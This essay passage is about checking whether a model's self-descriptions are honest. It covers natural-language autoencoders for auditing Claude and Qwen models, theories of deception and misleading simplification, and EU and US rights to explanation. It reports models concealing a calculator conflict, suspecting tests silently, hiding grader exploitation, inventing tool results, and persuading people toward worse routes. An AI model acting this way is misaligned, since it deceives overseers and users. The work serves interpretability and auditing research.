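If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a description that carries no information scores about 0. Anthropic's versions for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

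This procedure doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an internal state in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in a text. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries. The descriptions therefore start out as one model's guesses about another, and the question is how far later training replaces those guesses with information from the internal state.

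Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two advantages in using the verbalizer over asking the model a follow-up question. The verbalizer receives only one state, so it can't reread the whole conversation and draw new conclusions, as the model could when answering. Its reward also doesn't depend on hiding what the model might be trying to hide, whereas a model trying to hide something could lie in its answer.

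### What auditors have found

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The only apparent clue in the user's message was a mention of vodka, but the descriptions mentioned Russian even before that point. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

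In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate tracing of its features supported this.

The descriptions may also reveal when a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The model hardly ever wrote that it suspected a test. In a separate exercise, researchers trained a small Claude model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. Without the training data, an AI auditor that could read the descriptions found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared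 with less than 3% for auditors using other tools.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. The researchers checked claims about the text the model was reading, since these can be compared with the original. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about general themes were correct, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about specific details were. For example, the descriptions of a poem about a carrot and a rabbit included an invented line about a white jacket. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes and then checking them by other means.

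Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims made by an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Near the end of training, they added a reward for claims that another model could verify and a penalty for those it could refute. When they applied this from the beginning, the descriptions became vague, which avoids errors but isn't much use to an auditor. Longer training also made the descriptions worse on some tests even while the reconstructions kept improving, so the reconstruction score is an unreliable guide to how informative a description is.

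### A high score from false statements

Outside researchers tested this more severely by changing what the verbalizer learned at the start. They used Anthropic's published code and Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. In one experiment, they added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every initial summary. Later training removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, presumably because descriptions have a limited length and a sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information.

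In the most important experiment, the researchers told Claude to write false summaries. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. The researchers trained one version on these false summaries and another on ordinary ones, then gave both the usual reconstruction training.

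| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance recovered at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as "plausible" here if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text. The version that began with false summaries recovered almost as much variance as the other, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training for reconstruction did not correct it. That training also made the ordinary version less accurate than it had been at the start, when 21% of its claims were plausible.

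One explanation is that a small amount of true information is enough for much of the reconstruction. Even when Claude wrote falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which concerns this last word, contributes far more to the reconstruction than the rest. When the researchers trained a version on final paragraphs alone, it still recovered 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the text in a way that the reconstructor learns to decode, so that mentions of Portuguese fishing villages, for example, come to indicate Latin American textiles.

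The experiment used one small and fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Even the ordinary version was wrong more than nine times in ten, so the experiment compared two inaccurate versions, one worse than the other. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims, and a larger model might recover better from a false start. But Anthropic's version recovered only 0.61 of the variance, less than either version in the experiment, so a higher score doesn't explain why its descriptions are more accurate.

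### Identifying a state and describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld give a more general reason why the score can't establish that an explanation is correct. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and may be all that the reconstructor needs. The second part explains what the state does. If the second part adds nothing to the reconstruction, the researchers could delete it without changing the score. If it does contribute, it raises the score by bringing the reconstruction closer to the original state, and a false account with similar wording would raise the score nearly as much.

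The invented lender illustrates the difference. Suppose someone describes Anna to a clerk as the applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and a flagged postcode, and says the lender refused her because she was rude. The clerk will find the right file every time and could reproduce everything in it, but that is no evidence that she was rude.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the reconstructor is sensitive to whether claims are true. Removing true claims from a description degraded the reconstruction more than removing false ones did. But the effect was noisy, and removing false claims on a related subject had a larger effect than removing false claims on an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that this is to be expected if the score rewards being close to the right subject. All these claims were about the text the model was reading, rather than what the model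 was doing with it, which is what an overseer most wants to know.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) draws a similar distinction and evaluates each claim in a description separately instead of relying on the overall reconstruction. But it tests only whether a claim is true of the internal state, not whether the claim correctly describes what the model computes next.

### What the steering experiments establish

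The best reply to this criticism comes from experiments that do not rely on the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The descriptions of the model's state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor produce a state from each version. They then added the difference between these two states to the model's own state. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended with "mouse" or "house", although they estimated that the steering worked only about half the time.

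That result might mean only that the edit made the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem because the edit changed the apparent reason for the model's choice. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then edited the descriptions to mention a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward. With this edit, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with no edit or with a random change of the same kind.

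Šekrst and Geld accept these results but deny that they vindicate the score, because the word "penalty" led the reconstructor to a different state and only the steering revealed what that state did. They add that the change may have acted like an extra instruction in the prompt. If so, it shows that something in the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards, which is what Fraser-Taliante and colleagues suggest it is.

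Šekrst and Geld are right about the score. But steering is an intervention, like swapping Texas for California in the Dallas experiment, and it should count in favour of the descriptions that pass it. It is hard to decide how much it should count, because editing a description mainly tests the reconstructor's translation from words into a state, while the dispute is about the verbalizer's translation from a state into words.

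In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a small version of the method on Qwen3-1.7B and studied the model's solutions to mathematical problems, in which it often stops to write "Wait" and check its work. At breaks between paragraphs, Vitenko replaced the last part of the description with a prediction that the model would either express doubt or carry on. The table gives the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt.

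| Change to the state | Where the model had carried on | Where the model had written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Description edited to predict doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Description edited to predict carrying on | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The edits had the effects their wording suggested, and the random changes did not. But in the first column, the edit produced doubt when the model had been about to continue. A sentence can therefore steer the model even if it was false of the original state, so successful steering does not show that the original description was true. Vitenko also did not test whether a sentence written by hand would have worked equally well without the rest of the verbalizer's description.

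The second column is better evidence for the descriptions, especially when combined with another of Vitenko's findings. In a similar set of solutions, 43.6% of the descriptions written just before a "Wait" contained that word, compared with 1.7% of those written before an ordinary paragraph. So the verbalizer was detecting something about the next step before it happened, and editing that part of the description made the step less likely. Most of the doubt remained, perhaps because Vitenko deliberately made only a weak change.

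Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. An auditor would separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that describes what the state does, edit the second part, and steer the model with the resulting difference in the reconstruction. If the edit does not change the reconstruction, the auditor should mark the claim as unverified. Vitenko's first column suggests also inserting the same claim where the verbalizer did not make it, as a control. If the claim steers the model just as well there, the auditor has learned that the words can steer the model, but not whether they were true in the original case.

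### Cases with no independent record

The method is hardest to check by other means where auditors most want to use it. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, signs of suspicion tended to become less common in the descriptions. The signs became more common when the researchers pushed the model's internal states towards awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registers that a prompt looks artificial would behave the same way. This seems a fair objection to calling the state a belief, but an auditor may find it useful to know about either kind of state.

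One way to test a system's explanations of itself is to use cases where the truth is known. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the transcripts in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its internal states when it invented the result contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts contained similar phrases. This is good evidence that the method can expose some concealed inventions, at least in a small model.

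It has done less well at explaining why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing also showed 30 questions to Qwen with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen chose the wrong option, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the choice, and asked another model to judge the same thing from a description. These judgments improved early in training, but neither longer training nor the researchers' other improvements helped further.

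*Would this change your answer?* found that the descriptions did not help predict which edits to ordinary prompts would change a model's behaviour. They usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

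Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single internal state may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even a perfect translation of that state would not show whether Anna's postcode made the difference. It might accurately show that her postcode was flagged, that her debt was 12 and that a refusal was coming, but someone would still have to clear the flag and run the system again to answer her question.

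## Telling simplification from deception

The lender can clear the flag and run its program again to establish that Anna's postcode made the difference. It could still send her a letter that gives a single reason: "Your debt was too high." That reason is true, and it is useful because the lender would approve her with a debt of 10. But if Anna wants to know whether the lender treated her fairly, the letter hides the fact she most needs. Every explanation omits something, so an overseer must be able to tell ordinary omissions from deceptive ones.

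### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Philosophers usually define a lie by what the speaker believes and intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a speaker lies by telling someone something the speaker believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the comrade is elsewhere. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner lied but did not deceive anyone about where the comrade was.

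On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a belief that you know or believe is false. A true statement can do this. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a true but misleading answer like this a palter. Unlike lying, deception has to succeed, so if Anna sees through the lender's letter, the lender has only tried to deceive her.

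Philosophers disagree about whether withholding information can be deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that one person can deceive another by keeping them from learning something true. Critics reply that this leaves the other person ignorant rather than mistaken. A letter that gave no reasons would leave Anna ignorant of the postcode rule. The letter about her debt also encourages her to believe that the lender would refuse anyone with her income and debt. That is false, because the lender approved Ben.

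### Whether deception requires intent

Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects to hear about C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him, because they think deception has to be intentional. Chisholm and Feehan would still call this deception.

The dispute matters more for AI systems because researchers disagree about whether these systems have intentions. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, adds that an AI-written message can mislead people without any human intending it, as when a political campaign sends thousands of personalised texts that nobody on its staff has read. Several definitions therefore replace intent with something easier to establish.

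Deception could instead be defined by function rather than intention. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. This looks like deception, although a firefly presumably doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, extends the idea to people and counts behaviour as deceptive if its function is to mislead. This definition still excludes accidents like Steffi's. It would include a system that learned to give false explanations because its developers rewarded explanations that users trusted, and users trusted false ones more.

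Other definitions refer to incentives. Park and colleagues, whom Tarsney discusses, say that an AI system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The philosopher Leonard Dung similarly requires that the system behave as it does because the false beliefs serve its goals, but he treats "goals" only as a useful way to predict what the system will do.

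Tarsney himself defines deception only by its effect on the reader. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has all the available relevant information and enough time to think. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that her postcode affected the decision, and the letter about her debt lowers this to 20%. If she saw the full rule, she would put the chance near 100%, so the letter is deceptive about her postcode. The same letter brings her closer to the truth about how to get a loan, and it seems right that a letter can be honest about one question and deceptive about another.

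However, Tarsney counts information as available only if it is available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. The lender's rule is private, so the definition, taken literally, would not count the letter to Anna as deceptive. For explanations, available information also needs to include what the explainer knows or could easily find out.

Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on behaviour fail to distinguish deception from error. A language model that confidently describes something that doesn't exist moves the reader away from the truth, even if it has only made a mistake. Thormann proposes that a system strategically deceives someone only if it has internal states that work like a belief that the claim is false, a desire that the person accept it, and a belief that its behaviour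 will bring this about. These states can be so simple that Thormann would attribute a basic form of them even to a thermostat, because its temperature reading and target setting together determine what it does.

Thormann's definition is useful to someone looking inside a model for signs of strategic deception, since a skilled deceiver may behave like an honest system. But it leaves out many false explanations. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would count as deception only if Haiku had an internal record that it had not carried, and Lindsey and colleagues think it learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* draws a similar distinction between misleading outputs that are artefacts of training and those that a model selects because they achieve something. Haiku's account is probably an artefact, but a reader who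 believes it is as wrong about how Haiku adds as they would be if Haiku had selected it to mislead them.

So the choice of definition depends partly on what someone wants to know. It matters a great deal whether a model misleads people strategically when someone is deciding how dangerous it is. An overseer judging an explanation mainly needs to know what it led the reader to believe and whether the person or company that provided it could have avoided the error.

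### Four letters from the lender

The lender could simplify its rule in several ways, and they differ in how honest they are.

| Kind of explanation | Letter | If the applicant then saw the whole rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed simplification | To Anna: "Your debt was above our limit for your postcode. We have left out the calculation." | She would have no reason to change her mind about why the lender refused her |
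| Undisclosed but harmless simplification | To Dan: "Your debt was too high." | He would learn that his postcode lowered his score, but also that the lender would have refused him anyway |
| True statement chosen to mislead | To Anna: "Your debt was too high." | She would stop believing that the lender refuses everyone with her income and debt |
| False account offered as the mechanism | To Anna: "We refuse everyone with a debt above 10." | She would learn that the lender has no such rule, since it approved Ben with a debt of 12 |

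Dan and Anna receive the same explanation, but it is harmless only for Dan. A debt can be too high only relative to a limit. At Dan's income of 20, the lender accepts debts of up to 10 (20 − 2 × 10 = 0). A flagged postcode doesn't lower this limit, because the lender deducts the further 20 only when the debt is above 10. At Anna's income of 40, the lender accepts debts of up to 20 from people in other areas (40 − 2 × 20 = 0), but only up to 10 from people in hers. Her debt of 12 was therefore too high only because of where she lives.

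The true and false letters both lead Anna to reduce her debt, which is correct advice because she would succeed with a debt of 10. So good advice is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

The third letter counts as a palter only if someone at the lender chose the wording to mislead her. A clerk might have written it without knowing about the postcode rule, or a program might have produced it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, show how easily a letter could mislead without anyone intending it. They distinguish recourse, which means helping someone get a better decision next time, from contestability, which means giving them grounds to demand a review of the decision already made. Advice has to concern things a person can change, such as debt, but grounds for complaint usually concern things they can't easily change, such as race,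 sex or age. A program that mentions only changeable features will therefore tend to leave out the features that would justify a complaint, even if its developers only wanted to help.

A lender can also exploit this deliberately. Huang and Grote describe how the decision-maker can pick whichever possible changes suit its own interests. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, warn that the trend towards explanations that offer feasible advice makes such abuse possible, and they recommend that explanations aim at understanding instead.

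Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. They argue that a person should be able to object if a different race alone would have changed the result, even if race was not the main reason for the rejection. Anna's case supports them. Her debt took 24 points off her score and her postcode took off 20, so a letter that honestly named the largest deduction would still mention only her debt.

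They suggest letting people test a limited number of changes for themselves. Anna could then ask what would have happened with an unflagged postcode, and the lender could not choose the comparison for her. This seems a good safeguard, but she would first have to suspect her postcode. Some features may also matter only in combination. Huang and Grote describe a hiring model that rejected a woman who was not white. It would still have rejected her if she had been white or a man, but would have interviewed her if she had been both. With ten such features, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check, far more than any applicant could try under a limit.

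### Evidence that explanations can be made to reassure

Researchers first demonstrated this kind of manipulation on ordinary classifiers. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues showed how a company could make an unfair system appear fair, a practice called fairwashing. Many simple sets of rules may imitate an unfair model about equally well, so the company can search through them and publish one that looks fair. The surrogate that ignored postcodes and still agreed with the lender on 95 of 100 applicants would be well suited to fairwashing.

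In 2020 Slack and colleagues manipulated the feature scores themselves and, as Sullivan reports, hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. These methods test a system on varied inputs, many of which do not resemble real cases. A system can learn to recognise those inputs and apply a harmless rule to them, while still using the objectionable feature for real people. A lender could do the same with a system that ignores the postcode flag whenever an application looks artificial.

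These results show that someone can produce a misleading explanation, but not that people will believe it. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) altered a text classifier's explanations and found that the altered versions could fool people in an experiment with 200 participants.

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations could persuade people to act against their own interests. They showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. The participants chose a route, received a recommendation from an AI agent, and then chose again. The recommended route was usually longer, and the agents had no real reason for recommending it. Each agent exploited a research finding about which explanations people like or tend to ignore.

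| Agent | How it explained the recommendation | How often people changed their choice | Share who chose to install it in their car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | A long, truthful text about topics such as traffic signals and topography | over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | A comparison with slower routes only | over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | General formulas relating time, distance and speed | 15% | 6% |
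| Sociable | Flattery about the participant's good taste | 18% | 4% |

In all, 44 of the 50 participants (88%) changed their choice at least once. The remaining 12% in the last column chose not to install any agent. The researchers also built a fifth agent that recommended a worse route without explaining why, and listed the routes in a table by speed. This agent changed people's choices 10.7% of the time.

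The experiment was small and the stakes were low, since nobody had to drive the route. Some participants may reasonably have assumed that the agent knew something about the roads that the map did not show. The fifth agent also differed from the others in several ways, so its lower rate may be partly due to the table, which made the fastest route obvious. Even so, the two most persuasive agents did not need to make false statements about the routes. The exhaustive agent gave people too many irrelevant facts, and the contrastive agent chose favourable foils. An explicit foil helps a reader see which question an explanation answers, but it doesn't protect a reader who never thinks of a better comparison. Masters and colleagues recommend helping users make comparisons for themselves.

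In these experiments, researchers set out to mislead people, but outside the laboratory it is often harder to tell whether anyone intended to mislead. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes explanations that harm users although nobody intends to manipulate them. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) classifies deceptive explanations by intent. Unintentional deception comes from the limits of a method or from human biases, while intentional deception works through fabrication, concealment or manipulation.

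Tekkesinoglu also identifies a grey area, in which someone knows the limits of a method and ignores or exploits them. Suppose the lender's staff learn that their letters never mention postcodes, notice that applicants rarely complain, and decide not to look into it. Nobody designed the letters to deceive, but staff who keep sending them are no longer making an innocent mistake. Tekkesinoglu points out that auditors and regulators have difficulty telling such conduct from a good-faith choice of method.

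### A criterion for deceptive simplification

A simplification is deceptive if readers would withdraw the conclusion it suggested once they learned what it omitted, and the explainer knew or should have known that they would. This criterion covers the grey area between simplification and deception without treating every honest mistake as deception.

The first condition adapts Tarsney's definition by including information that only the explainer has. This distinguishes the two identical letters: with that information, Anna would withdraw her conclusion that the lender refuses everyone with her income and debt, but Dan would still accept that his debt was too high for his income. The conclusion an explanation invites also depends on the question. If Anna had asked only what to change before applying again, "reduce your debt to 10" would invite no conclusion about how the lender treats other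 people. If she had asked whether her postcode counted against her, "your debt was too high" would suggest that it had not.

The second condition concerns negligence. Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements they should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The same standard can apply to omissions, and to the people who choose or publish an explanation. The lender can clear a flag and run its program again in seconds, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that it never checked. A developer who has no practical way to test an explanation of a large network has a better excuse, provided they tell readers that the explanation is untested.

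It also matters whether the explainer had a better option. *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models* (Ryder, 2026) defines betrayal without referring to intent, as a model selecting misleading outputs for people who depend on it for information when more transparent alternatives are available. The lender had a more transparent alternative, since it could have added "and your postcode counted against you".

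The criterion has to refer to readers who typically ask Anna's question, not to one particular reader. Suppose Anna trusts the lender so completely that she would dismiss the postcode rule as unimportant even after reading it. She would not withdraw any of her conclusions, but her loyalty does not make the letter more honest. An overseer could show the letter to a sample of applicants, record their conclusions, and then show them the full rule to see whether they withdraw any. Tarsney suggests a similar comparison for evaluating AI models, but estimates that it would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. Testing one standard letter would take much less work.

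Readers may also abandon a true conclusion. In Tarsney's example, a system conceals evidence about vaccine side effects because the evidence might lead people to give up the well-supported belief that vaccines are generally safe. The criterion counts this as deception if enough readers would change their minds, while the traditional definition does not, because nobody acquires a false belief. Tarsney would also call it deceptive, since the alternative is to let developers or regulators decide which evidence people can handle. This seems the right result for explanations, although it stretches the ordinary meaning of "deception". The lender would not be entitled to hide its postcode rule from Anna in case she disagreed with it, even if it were sure the rule was fair.

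The criterion is too narrow in other cases. If the lender told Dan that it had not flagged his postcode, he could learn that it had and still accept the reason for his refusal, but the statement would be a lie if the lender knew it was false. An overseer therefore has to check separately whether an explanation's statements are true. The exhaustive agent in Masters and colleagues' experiment is a harder case, because it misled people by including too much. It seems best to treat information as omitted if a typical reader would not find it or could not tell that it was the part that mattered.

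### Teaching with false simplifications

Teachers often tell pupils things that are not strictly true. A physics teacher may tell a class that the particles of a gas don't interact, and the pupils will have to give up this belief when they study further. The criterion might therefore seem to count ordinary teaching as deception.

Teachers have good reason to teach this way. The accurate account may be too difficult for beginners, and the false one lets them learn a relation between pressure, volume and temperature that is very nearly true for many gases. The teacher gains nothing from the pupils' error, and a later course will correct it. Most pupils who later learn the full theory would probably approve of having started with the simpler one.

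Whether the lesson is deceptive depends on what it leads pupils to conclude. If the teacher uses the assumption to explain how pressure changes with volume, pupils can later drop the assumption and keep what they learned. If they leave thinking that no gas particle ever affects another, the lesson has misled them, and the teacher could have prevented this by saying "suppose that the particles don't interact". Those words make the lesson no harder to follow, so the need to simplify rarely justifies leaving such a warning out.

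The defence is much weaker for explanations of decisions. The lender will not correct its first account later, as a teacher might in a later course, and Anna may decide whether to complain based on the letter alone. The lender also benefits if she doesn't complain.

### Whether the reader agreed to the simplification

People can also knowingly accept a falsehood because it is convenient. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's example, two party guests talk about "the man drinking a martini", although both know he is drinking something else. Neither deceives the other, because the phrase only serves to pick him out. Sullivan's example is the London Tube map, which straightens the lines and distorts the layout of the tunnels. Passengers who know this can use the map to change trains without being misled, and would not use it to locate the tunnels.

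If readers' consent makes a simplification honest, that consent has to be informed. Anna's is informed only if she knows what kind of thing is missing and whether it could affect the answer to her question. Printing "this explanation is simplified" on every letter would tell her neither. She could reasonably take it to mean that the lender had rounded some figures or left out a formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people commonly think manipulation undermines the validity of consent. If the lender persuaded applicants to choose a "short explanation" without telling them that short explanations never mention postcodes, their choice would not excuse the omission.

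Suppose instead that the lender offers Anna a short explanation, which lists only what she can change, and a full one, which also covers her postcode and anything else that affected the decision. If she chooses the short one because she only wants the loan, the lender has not deceived her, even though she learns less than she could have. She knows what the list is for and can ask for the full explanation later.

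## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The lender may not be free to decide how much to tell Anna. In the European Union and the United States, people have legal rights to some explanation when an automated system makes a decision about them or a lender refuses them credit. The laws require explanations of different things, so a letter that complies with one may not comply with another.

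### A refused phone contract in Vienna

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to provide this information.

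The agency replied that its method was a trade secret and that it had told CK enough. It had given her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information did not let her understand how the agency had reached the score. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had met its obligations, although the agency had told her nothing more.

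The court that heard CK's challenge to the city's decision noticed a more serious problem. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. If so, the agency had explained a different calculation from the one that counted against her. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the GDPR requires, and it answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

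The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful to the process used. If the agency's account differed from the real assessment, the agency had to explain the real one, including why the two results differed.

The explanation also has to suit its reader. The Court compared translations of "meaningful" and found that some emphasise usefulness and others relevance or importance, while the English and German words also suggest that the information should be easy to understand. It treated these meanings as complementary. It said the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

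### Why a formula is not enough

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive at least the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. But the Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. For EU law, this largely settles the philosophers' dispute about whether a network's weights explain its output, because even if they do, sending them to an applicant would not meet the requirement.

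The agency must instead describe its procedure so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used, however complex the calculation is.

The Court also suggested a counterfactual explanation, which might be both short and informative. It said the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent a change in the data considered would have led to a different result, but it left that decision to the Vienna court.

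The judgment does not specify which changes the explanation should cover. A lender could try to satisfy it by telling Anna only that she would have succeeded with a debt of 10. That reading seems too narrow, because the Court referred to the data taken into account, which in her case include her postcode. The Court also wanted people to be able to contest decisions, and advice about her debt alone would give Anna no grounds to do so.

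How much detail "procedure" requires is also a matter of interpretation. A lender probably doesn't have to tell Anna whether its program calculates a score or a required income, since the Court did not want a description of every step and knowing this would not help her contest the refusal. A surrogate that wrongly omitted her postcode would probably not meet the requirement, because it would misdescribe which data the lender used.

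### Who may see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Protecting a secret should not leave the applicant with no information.

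The same procedure may be needed to check whether an explanation is true. The expert had proposed giving CK a list of scores that the agency produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could test its account, but such a list could reveal other people's data. The Vienna court asked whether CK had to receive enough information to verify that the decision was really based on what the agency told her. The Court's formal answer requires an explanation of the procedure actually used but does not mention a right to verify it personally. This may mean that an authority or court will have to do at least some of the checking.

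Anna's lender could not leave its postcode rule out of her letter just by calling the rule a trade secret. An authority might let the lender withhold the full list of flagged areas, but there seems to be less reason not to tell Anna that her own postcode counted against her.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires the organisation using an AI system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in reaching the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

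The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. But the Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so the article would cover Anna's lender only if a system had learned the rule from data or derived it in a similar way.

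Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 therefore does not apply whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. On that reading, Article 86 matters mainly when a person makes the final decision. Anna would rely on the GDPR if software refused her automatically, but she might need Article 86 if a loan officer refused her after looking at a score. This would explain why Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role, since an applicant cannot otherwise tell whether the officer followed the score or made an independent judgment.

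BEUC also argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should guide the interpretation of Article 86, because both concern a right to an explanation and use the word "meaningful". This is plausible, but the GDPR refers to the "logic involved", while Article 86 refers to the "main elements" of the decision, which seems to allow a lender to leave out minor factors. BEUC goes further and says an explanation should help people discover breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight. That would make the right more useful, but Article 86 does not say so, and BEUC was asking for official guidelines to clarify the point.

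It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted shortly before then, postponed many of the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026.

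Two other provisions make this doubtful in practice. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so a lender could argue that its system does not yet count as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender with an older system might therefore not have to explain its decision to Anna under Article 86, even in 2028. A court could read the amended text differently.

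### Refusing credit in the United States

The US rules are older and narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a statement of specific reasons or tell them how to obtain one. The question is which factors were mainly responsible for the refusal. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out what the regulation and its official interpretations require:

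- The statement must be specific and give the principal reason or reasons. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.
- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

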